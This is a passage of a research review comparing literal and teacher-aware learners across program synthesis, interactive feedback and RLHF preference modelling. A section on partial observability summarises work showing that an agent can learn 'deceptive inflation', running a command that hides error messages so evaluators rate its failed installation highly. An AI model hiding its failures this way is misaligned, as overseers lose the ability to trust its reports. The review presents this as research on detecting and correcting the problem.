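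One robot was a literal learner that picked at random among the patterns that fitted the examples. The other was teacher-aware and used the same three steps as the tables for regular expressions, repeated for each new example. Even a small shift in belief can matter, because the teacher-aware robot always shows its top guess. Suppose the target is a line segment on a row of four squares, and the person marks the two middle squares as filled. Four segments fit. The literal learner gives each a probability of 25%, while the teacher-aware learner gives 31% to the segment that covers only the two marked squares and between 19% and 28% to each of the others. If the person meant the shortest segment, the teacher-aware robot is right every time, while the literal robot is right one time in four.

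In the trial, 48 people recruited online each taught ten patterns to both robots. They needed 2.8 fewer symbols per pattern with the teacher-aware robot (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22). The trend line that Pu and colleagues fitted to the results gives averages of about 8.1 symbols for the literal robot and 5.3 for the teacher-aware one, a reduction of about a third. When asked which robot was easier, 77% of participants chose the teacher-aware one.

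The participants' comments help explain the difference. Several marked corners or outlines for the teacher-aware robot and let it infer the size, but had to place additional pebbles to show the literal robot where the pattern stopped. Participants also seem to have improved with practice, mainly with the teacher-aware robot, although the difference in improvement between the robots was not quite significant (p < 0.07).

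Pu and colleagues also replaced the people with a simulated informative teacher, and the two robots then did not differ significantly (p = 0.6), though the test covered only ten patterns and could have missed a modest difference. The simulated teacher chose its examples to suit a literal learner, so the literal robot did well. People were significantly less efficient than the simulated teacher when they taught the literal robot, but not when they taught the teacher-aware one. This suggests that the teacher-aware robot needed fewer examples from people because it could fill in what they left out.

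A simpler method may provide much of the same benefit. Pu and colleagues wrote a fixed preference for patterns with fewer animals and then for those with fewer kinds of animals. With the simulated teacher, a robot using this preference needed 3.8 examples on average, compared with 3.34 for the teacher-aware robot. But nobody had to design a preference for the teacher-aware robot. No person tried the robot with the fixed preference, so the 2.8 symbols measure the gain over a robot with no preference.

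### Two examples instead of five

The next trial used regular expressions instead of patterns. Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, asked 30 people, mostly graduate students, to convey expressions by typing strings of 0s and 1s. Each person conveyed four target expressions, each to both a literal and a teacher-aware program. The programs chose from 350 expressions. Half of the participants could enter only strings that matched the target, while the other half could also enter strings that didn't match.

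When people could give only strings that the expression should match, they succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with the teacher-aware program and 29 of 60 with the literal one. When they could also give strings that the expression should reject, the results were nearly equal, at 59 of 60 and 58 of 60. A literal learner can therefore do about as well if people have a way to rule out its wrong guesses.

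However, doing so takes more work. Across the whole trial, people gave a median of two examples to the teacher-aware program and five to the literal one, with means of 3.1 and 5.5. The reduction was significant whether or not people could use non-matching strings. People also found non-matching strings harder to think of, and even those who could use them started with a matching string in 87% of tasks. The teacher-aware program could usually work with matching strings. About 87% of participants preferred that program.

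Five participants who struggled with the literal program blamed themselves. All five successfully conveyed the same expression to the teacher-aware program, so their examples were probably not the problem. Six others wanted to enter a string again, some to emphasise it. Repeating a string can't help the literal program, because the second copy rules out no further expressions.

As in the grid trial, the literal program was a weak baseline. It chose at random among the expressions that fit the examples. Many real systems choose the shortest one, but that rule fails here because the shortest expression in this set matches every string. A fairer baseline would assume that people pick at random among the true examples. Neither trial tested such a baseline, although that assumption alone provided most of the improvement in the four-pattern case.

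Pu and colleagues also ran a live trial in the paper that supplied the four-pattern case. They expanded the set to 3,500 expressions, too many for the full teacher-aware calculation to run while a person waits, so they used a faster approximation. Eight people from their institution each tried to convey four expressions to both programs. The teacher-aware program succeeded in 30 of 32 attempts (93.75%) and the literal one in 21 (65.63%). The teacher-aware program also needed fewer examples when it succeeded. The gap in success rates is large, but with only eight participants, one or two unusual people could change it noticeably.

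### Giving both programs the same examples

In a live trial, people adapt to the program they are using, so the two programs receive different examples. Pu and colleagues therefore took the examples people had typed in the two earlier trials and fed them to each program in the original order. The table gives the share of targets each program found, using the full teacher-aware calculation.

| Task | Program that the person was teaching | Literal program | Teacher-aware program |
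|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns | Literal | 64% | 75% |
| Grid patterns | Teacher-aware | 15% | 92% |
| Regular expressions | Literal | 28% | 88% |
| Regular expressions | Teacher-aware | 13% | 82% |

The 15% and 13% make the literal program look worse than it is. In the original trials, people saw the program's guess after every example, chose the next example to correct it, and stopped when the guess was right. If the teacher-aware program found the target after two examples, the record contains only those two. If the literal program's guess was still wrong at that point, a person teaching it would have given another example. In the replay, the literal program gets no more examples, and Pu and colleagues count the attempt as a failure.

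The records from people teaching the literal program are more useful for a comparison. Those people were correcting the literal program's mistakes, so they did not tailor their examples to the teacher-aware program. The teacher-aware program still found more of the targets, by 11 percentage points for the patterns and 60 for the regular expressions.

In the replay, the literal program found only 28% of the expressions from examples that people had given to it, and chance probably explains much of this. The program picks at random among the expressions that fit, and people had stopped giving examples as soon as it picked the right one. In the replay it picked at random again from the same examples, so it often picked a wrong one. The teacher-aware program depends less on chance because it usually ranks one expression clearly above the others.

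### Expressions that people actually ask for

*Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (Vaduguru, Fried and Pu, 2023) studies a task closer to everyday programming than strings of 0s and 1s. It uses regular expressions modelled on those people ask about in online programming forums, such as one that matches a capital letter followed by a certain number of digits. There are too many of these expressions to list in a table, so Vaduguru and colleagues used two neural networks. One proposes examples for a target expression, and the other guesses the expression from the examples. At each step, the training procedure samples possible examples and expressions, uses the calculation for an informative teacher to find the most informative example in the sample, and keeps that example. Both networks then train on the examples it has kept.

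Eleven people conveyed 340 expressions in total, with up to ten examples for each. They used one of three programs, without knowing which:

- A program trained on randomly chosen examples found 43.4% of the targets.
- The same program with extra training on sets of examples that people had written for 400 expressions found 58.7%.
- The program trained on simulated informative examples found 66.1%.

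The standard errors are between four and five percentage points, so the last two programs may be equally good. Both clearly did better than the first. Using a theoretical model of how people teach therefore worked at least as well as using 400 human-written sets of examples. This reduces the number of examples people have to write for training, in addition to any reduction for the person using the program. Vaduguru and colleagues still used another 40 human-written sets to decide when to stop training.

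The comparison with the first program is also a tougher test than the ones in the grid and 0-and-1 trials. Vaduguru and colleagues call this program literal, but they trained it on strings drawn at random from those that match or don't match each target. It is probably close to the fairer baseline that the other trials lacked, and modelling an informative teacher still added about 23 percentage points.

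In all of these trials, the researchers showed participants an exact target on the screen. Someone reformatting a spreadsheet or looking for a car often has only a rough idea of the goal and may change their mind. They may choose examples less carefully, and a program that infers a lot from each choice could then draw the wrong conclusion. The participants in the regular-expression trials with 30 and eight people also came mostly or entirely from universities, and were probably more comfortable with formal rules than most users.

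### Do people steer without being told to?

A teacher-aware learner that expects steering can help only if people steer. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) showed 21 people a curve. An optimiser, a program that could not see the curve, tried to find its highest point by picking positions along the horizontal axis and asking the participant how high the curve was there. Participants could enter any height, and their score depended on the highest point the optimiser found.

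People were asked only for the height, but most answers were far from the true value. For example, someone who wanted the optimiser to search further to the left could exaggerate the height of a point on that side. The average answer was 19.7 away from the truth, on a scale where 0 is the truth and 100 is the largest distortion the screen allowed.

With these false answers, people scored higher than the same optimiser did with truthful answers (p < 0.001), and their scores rose faster from one question to the next (p = 0.031). Only two of the 21 people scored lower than the optimiser did with truthful answers. One said they hadn't understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see what would happen. People who already knew about this kind of optimisation did not score higher overall, but they seemed to reach a good score in fewer questions (p = 0.042).

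The optimiser treated every answer as literal, so this experiment matches the second row in the table of simulated pairs, an informative teacher with a literal learner, except that the teachers are people. Colella and colleagues did not test an optimiser designed to account for steering. They also made steering unusually easy by showing people the optimiser's current estimate of the curve and how uncertain it was at each point. In a small pilot without this display, people were much less able to steer.

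Few everyday systems show users the effect of each answer, as the optimiser did, but people try to steer them anyway. In the survey by Cen and colleagues, some participants said they ignore content they like so that a platform won't recommend too much of it. A literal learner would treat this as a lack of interest. But because platform users have to guess the effect of their actions, a teacher-aware learner can't rely on their steering being accurate.

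### Larger and more recent trials

No one appears to have directly replicated the word search or the program-synthesis trials in 2025 or 2026. The word search and the four trials with patterns or regular expressions had 107 participants in total. Yewen Pu co-wrote all four program-synthesis papers, so no independent group has confirmed those results.

The closest recent trial is larger but tests something else. Mirenzi and Admoni had 101 people teach a simulated learner by showing it pairs of examples, with the better one marked. Each person took turns with a simulated second teacher, so they could lose track of what the learner already knew. In one condition, the learner told them nothing. In another, it showed them a pair that summarised its own belief. In the third, it estimated what the person thought it knew and showed the pair that would best correct their mistakes about it.

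The third method led to the best final result, but part of that result came from the simulated teacher's lessons. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement from the participants' own lessons, the third method did better than silence but not better than the simple summary. The learner also learned from each pair without inferring why the teacher had chosen it. The trial therefore supports telling teachers what the learner knows, but it doesn't test whether a learner gains by inferring why they chose their examples.

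*Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) instead reduces the number of examples needed by asking better questions. A language model proposes programs that fit the examples so far and estimates how plausible each one is. The system then picks the input whose output would best separate the candidates. If the language model gives the right program a probability of 1 in 1,024 and every answer provides at least one bit of information, the search stops after at most ten questions. On a set of programming problems, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model that chose its own questions, and it used up to 10.5 fewer examples.

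The largest of these savings is well above the two or three examples that people saved with teacher-aware programs, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Chan and Cotterell's system worked on harder programs, and an automatic checker answered its questions instead of a person. The system also picked each input, and only one output was correct, so a truthful teacher had no choice of answer from which the system could infer anything more. A model of the teacher can save examples only if people pick the examples themselves or, as in the word search, have some freedom in how they answer.

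## Does a better model of human judgement get more out of feedback?

People often train AI systems by rating what an agent did or saying which of two outputs they prefer, rather than by choosing examples. This gives them less room to be informative, but their answers still depend on their habits, how they compare things and how much they saw. In small tasks, agents that allowed for these factors learned from less feedback or avoided errors that more feedback would not have corrected. There is much less evidence for large language models, although comparisons are a standard part of their training.

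### How an agent learns a reward from comparisons

To tune a language model, developers collect prompts with two responses each and ask annotators which response is better. They then train a reward model, a network that scores each response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the most common method, which predicts the annotator's choice with the two-option form of Boltzmann rationality, using the scores as rewards and setting β to 1. The resulting formula is also known as the Bradley–Terry model.

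Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. If both responses have the same score, that probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response scores one unit higher, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it scores one unit lower, the loss rises to 1.31. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score well.

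The formula uses a simple human model, which assumes that all annotators share one set of scores, are equally careful, and know what they are judging. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that, in practice, an annotator may prefer a response because it is longer, or reward a confident answer that is wrong. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people's preferences can also be circular. Someone may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

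### What silence means

Before language models became common, researchers were already questioning such assumptions for simpler feedback, in which a trainer can reward or punish an agent after each action. Many earlier algorithms counted a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1 and looked for the action with the highest average. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, objected that trainers also differ in when they give no feedback. Many dog trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, so their silence means the dog made a mistake. If a trainer only punishes mistakes, silence means the action was correct.

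Their algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), assumes that the trainer first judges whether the action was correct and gets this wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ if the action seemed correct, and with probability μ₋ if it seemed wrong. This gives

P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε) · μ₊ + ε · μ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = ε · μ₊ + (1 − ε) · μ₋

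Suppose a trainer misjudges 5% of actions and stays silent after 10% of those that seem correct and 90% of those that seem wrong. The trainer is then silent after 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones. If the agent has four possible actions and considers each equally likely to be correct, silence after one of them lowers its probability from 25% to 5%. A punishment would lower it to 2%, so silence is nearly as informative. If the trainer is equally likely to stay silent whether an action seems correct or wrong, the agent learns nothing from silence.

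A version called I-SABL estimates the trainer's habits during training. Once the agent has learned the correct action in some situations from explicit feedback, it can check how often the trainer stays silent after correct and wrong actions in those situations.

Loftin and colleagues tested both versions online with people who taught an animated dog to run towards approaching rats. In the first study, 71 people finished training at least one dog. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two algorithms that averaged numerical rewards. SABL ignored silence in this study, so its advantage probably came from treating each reward or punishment as evidence about which action was correct. The second study, which 26 people completed, tested the value of silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which still ignored silence.

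The size of this benefit depends on the trainers. Both studies recruited partly from dog-training communities, and in 125 of 227 sessions people mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored wrong ones. In a later study with paid online workers, 85% of the sessions with a dog included frequent use of both reward and punishment, so the agent could learn less from a trainer's silence.

In a task with simulated trainers and 192 possible target behaviours, I-SABL needed 69 steps on average to identify the right behaviour when the trainer mostly gave rewards, compared with 153 for SABL when it ignored silence. When the trainer mostly gave punishments, I-SABL needed on average 76 steps and 15 explicit responses from the trainer, while SABL needed 191 steps and 37 responses. The two algorithms did about equally well when the trainer gave both rewards and punishments. When SABL assumed the opposite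 of the trainer's real habits, it failed to learn the behaviour in most runs.

The same question now arises with chatbots. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model reads past conversations and classifies what users said next as positive or negative feedback. Its instructions list moving on to the next stage as a typical positive sign. This assumption is fixed for every user, so the model could mistake giving up and moving on for positive feedback.

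### Praise for getting better

SABL assumes that feedback on an action depends only on whether that action is correct. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that it also depends on how the agent has been behaving. Their participants trained a virtual dog over three rounds to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the third round, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided those squares but wasn't the shortest. Participants rated the first step of this route on a scale from −50 to 50. The average rating was +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly in the earlier rounds, −18.3 if it had already been taking the mediocre route, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best one.

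MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as a measure of improvement, which reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it also chooses that first action as usual. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the agent almost always picks the worst, the middle action has an advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), of about +1 and earns praise. That advantage falls to about −1 once the agent almost always picks the best action, so the middle action then earns criticism. The advantage of the best action shrinks towards zero as the agent adopts it, which fits the common habit of praising an action less once the learner has mastered it.

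Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses feedback f to change the parameters θ that control the agent's behaviour:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that would raise this probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) gives rare actions a larger update, to make up for the agent having fewer chances to receive feedback on them. If people's feedback equals the advantage, the agent settles on behaviour that no small change would improve. COACH treats silence as zero feedback, so it can't learn from silence as I-SABL does.

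MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. An earlier algorithm called TAMER, which treats feedback as an estimate of how good an action is, learned only three of them. In a separate test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it one more reward, but this was smaller than TAMER's estimate for staying still, so TAMER lowered the estimate and the robot drove forward.

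The robot's only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew how the algorithm worked, so the result may not hold for ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to Minecraft agents that learn directly from screen pixels.

### Judging the result or the decision

Comparisons raise a similar problem when the two options are short clips of an agent's behaviour. The usual formula scores each clip by adding up the rewards the agent collects in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge whether the agent made good decisions. They measure this by regret. If each action has a predictable result, the regret of a clip is

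regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V\*(end)),

where V\* is the total reward that an agent could still collect from a given position if it made no mistakes. Regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best available. The rest of the formula stays the same, except that each clip's score is now its regret with a minus sign.

Suppose a delivery van is four steps from its destination and loses 1 point for every step. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and the other shows it driving two steps away.

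| Clip | Sum of rewards | V\* at the start | V\* at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −2 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Away from the destination | −2 | −4 | −6 | 4 |

The sums are equal, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip half of the time. The regret formula predicts that 98% will choose the clip of the van driving towards its destination. The two formulas can also give different predictions when luck affects the reward. For example, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins a large reward.

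Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game, then collected 1,812 comparisons from them. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret formula and 0.62 for the formula that sums rewards, while random guessing would give 0.69. The formulas therefore gave people's choices a typical probability of roughly 57% and 54%, a small difference.

The choice of formula still affected how much data the agent needed. When Knox and colleagues divided the comparisons into sets of about 18 to 90, the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than the sum formula. With sets of about 180 or more, both formulas always did. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the sum formula. Without them, that formula produced worse driving than picking actions at random.

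In some tasks, an agent that learns from sums can't work out the right behaviour, however many comparisons it sees. Suppose the van earned 1 for every step instead of losing 1. This would raise the sum of every two-step clip by the same amount, so the formula would predict the same comparisons. But the best plan would now be to drive around forever. An agent that learns from sums can't tell these two tasks apart, but regret differs between them. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify a reward that leads to the right behaviour.

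The regret model has drawbacks too. It assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is harder in tasks they don't know well. The agent also has to compute the best possible behaviour for every reward function it considers, and Knox and colleagues used an approximation to make this practical.

If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by total reward, it may learn each action's advantage over the best possible behaviour and use that as a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The difference between regret and total reward matters less in standard language-model training, where annotators compare single responses, and is more likely to matter for agents that work through many steps.

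### Changing the people instead of the formula

Designers can also keep a simple formula and help people follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They checked whether the formula predicted the choices of the people they had helped better than those of a control group.

| Change | People per group | Closer to sums? | Closer to regret? |
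|---|---|---|---|
| Show the sum or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teach them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

Showing people the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Teaching people is practical, but the regret lesson didn't carry over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the lesson tired people out, and those who took it did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because in the new game the regret model fitted untrained people's choices better than the sum model fitted the choices of people trained to use sums.

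Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effect is hard to predict. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people slightly towards sums. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to make people consider the van's final position moved them significantly towards regret instead.

People's answers can become more predictable without becoming more useful. After people learned to calculate sums, the formula predicted their choices much better, but an agent that learned rewards from those choices drove worse than one that learned from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the weakness shown in the van example, that sums can't distinguish between some rewards.

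Annotators may also change their answers without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed that their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. They were acting as informative teachers, but the usual formula treats their answers as their own judgement.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

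Even a careful evaluator can reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, extend the usual formula to cover this. If G is the total reward of what really happened, the evaluator compares the totals they expect, given what they saw:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (E[G | seen of A] − E[G | seen of B])))

In their example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log of its work. The agent can run a command that hides error messages. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a log without errors, they will prefer it to one that shows a failed installation, and standard training will teach the agent to hide its failures. If the evaluator is too suspicious, the agent may instead fill the log with details to prove it did the work, even though the evaluator would prefer a short one.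 Lang and colleagues call the first problem deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

Suppose a given outcome always looks the same to the evaluator, and standard training prefers an agent that isn't truly optimal to one that is. They prove that the preferred agent must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the optimal agent.

An agent that knows what the evaluator believes can sometimes correct for this, but not always. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, and the evaluator considers both cases equally likely. If the evaluator's answers show that they value this log at 5, they may value each case at 5. But they may also value success without the command at 0 and success with it at 10, because the average is the same. No number of comparisons can show which is right,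 and an agent that assumed the second would have a reason to hide errors.

Lang and colleagues give the exact condition for recovering the true objective. Any change to the rewards that alters the total for some sequence of events must also alter the total that the evaluator expects from at least one possible observation. When this holds, unlimited comparisons determine the true totals up to an added constant, which doesn't change the best behaviour. The condition fails in the example with hidden errors but holds in the one with the long log, because there the only change in totals that wouldn't affect the evaluator's answers can't result from any assignment of rewards to individual states.

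Lang and colleagues used a simulated evaluator in four versions of these tasks. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons had left the objective ambiguous.

These agents knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly, which no real system would. Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result when the condition holds. If it fails, some of the objectives that fit the answers lead to worse behaviour than standard training does.

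People also can't realistically hold a probability for every possible sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes instead that they think in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped a ball. The true value of an outcome is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the person values that feature. The person judges the outcome using the same values, but with the strengths they believe are present. In a 2017 experiment, evaluators watching a video praised a simulated robot hand because it seemed to be holding a ball, though the hand was only in front of it. An agent that knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their praise to grasping.

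The features also make it easier to see when feedback is ambiguous. Suppose a person values code that works and code that is tidy, but always believes that a program has both qualities to the same degree. Their feedback then shows only the combined value of the two qualities. Feedback on one program that they recognise as working but untidy would separate the two values. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs, across everything they could observe, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. If working code were always equally tidy, the combined value would be enough to evaluate any program.

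The agent can also use a model that is broader than the person's actual beliefs, as long as it can represent every objective and every pattern of feedback that those beliefs allow and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models. Their work is theoretical, and they leave experiments to others.

### Richer models in language-model training

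Recent work on language models has focused on differences between annotators. Suppose 30% of annotators prefer response A by 4 units and 70% prefer response B by 1 unit. On average, A is better by half a unit. But A wins only 48% of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on the pooled answers will rank B slightly higher. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that the types of annotators can't be identified from comparisons between two responses, only from rankings of at least three.

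The time people take to answer could provide the missing information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it clearly favours one of them, and tends to decide faster when their preference is stronger. If we ignore the time, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. In the version that *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses, a person with a preference of 4 units decides in about half the time of someone with a preference of 1 unit. That paper proves that a reward model given only a new person's choices can't always adapt to that person, and that adding response times removes this obstacle. In practice, an annotator may also be slow because a response is long or they were distracted, which would weaken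 the signal.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tests lowering β for answers that a cognitive bias has probably distorted. A second language model judges how likely this distortion is for each comparison. The resulting model was more rational than one trained with a fixed β, even when the data was strongly biased. However, the method depends on the judge, which may share some of the biases it is supposed to detect.

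All of these methods assume that annotators have stable preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) questions this with an experiment on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly swap an annotator's answer for the opposite one and check whether the annotator notices. If people often accept the swapped answer as their own, a better formula for their errors will be of limited use, because some of their answers may not reflect a stable preference.

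## What happens when people do not behave as the model says?

An agent that learns from people can mistake someone doing a task for someone teaching, or it can miss a lesson that someone meant to give. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that the first mistake never leads to better results than the second. They also tested robots on demonstrations from real people and found something the proof did not predict: a robot that took the demonstrations literally did at least as well as one that assumed it was being taught, even when people were trying to teach.

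### Four pairings and a three-step proof

Milli and Dragan treat learning from a person as an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. Both receive the same payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's guess about the goal. Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when person H works with robot R. There are two kinds of person and two kinds of robot:

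- H₀ is a literal teacher.
- R₀ is a literal learner. It responds to H₀ as well as any robot could.
- H₁ is an informative teacher, who does at least as well with R₀ as a literal teacher would.
- R₁ is a teacher-aware learner. It responds to H₁ as well as any robot could.

The four pairings then always have the same order:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

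1. No robot does better with H₁ than R₁ does, so U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀).
2. H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, so U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀).
3. No robot does better with H₀ than R₀ does, so U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The human and robot do at least as well when the robot misses the teaching, U(H₁, R₀), as when it expects teaching that isn't there, U(H₀, R₁). The proof allows the informative teacher to be irrational in any way that doesn't make them worse than a literal one, but it assumes that the robots respond perfectly to the teacher they expect. The simulated word searches by Peltola and colleagues produced the same order.

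Milli and Dragan illustrate the two mistakes with a robot that watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If grass is allowed, a literal teacher is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while an informative teacher always takes the grass. If it isn't, both take the pavement. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three, while a teacher-aware robot rules it out.

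We can compare the mistakes by assigning points to each outcome. Suppose the robot earns 3 points for crossing the grass if that is allowed, loses 1 point if it isn't, and gets nothing for going round. Even with only a one-in-three chance that crossing is allowed, it gains a third of a point on average, so the literal robot always crosses. The teacher-aware robot crosses only if the person did.

| Teacher | Literal robot | Teacher-aware robot |
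|---|---|---|
| Informative | 1 | 1.5 |
| Literal | 1 | 0.75 |

These averages follow the ranking, but the ranking is not enough to decide which robot to build. The teacher-aware robot gains 0.5 points with an informative teacher and loses 0.25 with a literal one, so it scores higher overall if more than a third of people are informative. The literal robot's advantage is that it never does worse than its designers planned for when it meets an unexpected kind of teacher.

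### How people behave when they are showing

The real demonstrations came from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). In its second experiment, 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or dangerous, and participants lost 2 points for stepping on a dangerous tile. This gave eight possible reward functions, and participants knew which one applied in each round.

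In one condition, participants simply did the task for points. In the other, they also expected another person to watch their route and then cross a different grid, and they earned that person's points as a bonus. The analysis covers 58 people because data were missing for two others.

People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were demonstrating it took detours to visit several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth between safe tiles. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people only doing the task. They did not score significantly fewer points, because detours over safe tiles lost them no points. People might demonstrate less when it takes more effort.

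Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard algorithm that infers rewards without assuming that the routes were chosen to teach. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards when the routes came from people who were showing. This supports the second step of the proof, in which an informative teacher helps even a literal learner.

Ho and colleagues' model of an informative teacher fitted people who were demonstrating a task better than a model of someone just doing it, but the demonstrators also did things it did not predict. In the first experiment, participants walked to one of three goals. For two of the goals, the model correctly predicted that demonstrators would choose the less ambiguous path more often than people who were just doing the task. For the third, it predicted no difference, but demonstrators swerved on the way more often. Ho and colleagues suggest that they wanted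 to signal that they were heading directly for that goal. A learner that used this model to interpret a teacher could treat the swerves only as noise, or as evidence for something the person did not mean.

### A literal robot for people who teach

Milli and Dragan gave the routes from the second experiment to a literal robot and a teacher-aware robot, and each picked one of the eight reward functions. Both robots modelled people as Boltzmann-rational. The literal robot's model assumed that people favour actions that lead to more points. The teacher-aware robot's model added a bonus to those points for every step that raised a literal robot's belief in the true reward function.

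When simulated people followed these models exactly, the teacher-aware robot did better with informative teachers. With real people, the two mistakes came out in the order the proof predicts, and the difference between them was significant. But when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the teacher-aware one, though not significantly. Modelling the teacher therefore did no measurable harm, but it brought no measurable benefit either, even though Milli and Dragan used settings that earlier work had matched to human demonstrations.

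Part of the explanation may be that some people in the teaching group did not teach. The teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of the people asked to teach, while the literal model fit better for 89.7% of those who were only doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the teacher-aware robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

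They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles, acting informatively at each step with probability α. When every simulated person had the same α of 0.5, the best single value, the teacher-aware robot was right 97% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated person had the α that best fitted one real participant, so differences between people reduced accuracy more than a moderate average α did.

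However, at 90% the teacher-aware robot would still have beaten the literal one. So real people must also have departed from the model in some other way, which Milli and Dragan did not identify.

In the program-synthesis trials, by contrast, teacher-aware programs clearly needed fewer examples from people. Those participants saw the program's guess after every example and could adjust, whereas the people on the grid got no feedback and believed they were teaching a person. The literal robot was also a stronger baseline than the literal programs, which only discarded ideas that the examples contradicted. The robot accounted for how likely a person was to take each route, which left less for a model of teaching to add.

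Experiments with artificial teachers can also favour learners that model the teacher. In simulations from *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz, 2024), learners that took language literally struggled with a speaker that left things for the listener to infer, while learners that modelled the speaker did significantly better. Those speakers were programs, so the learners did not face the unexpected human behaviour that seems to have hurt the teacher-aware robot's performance.

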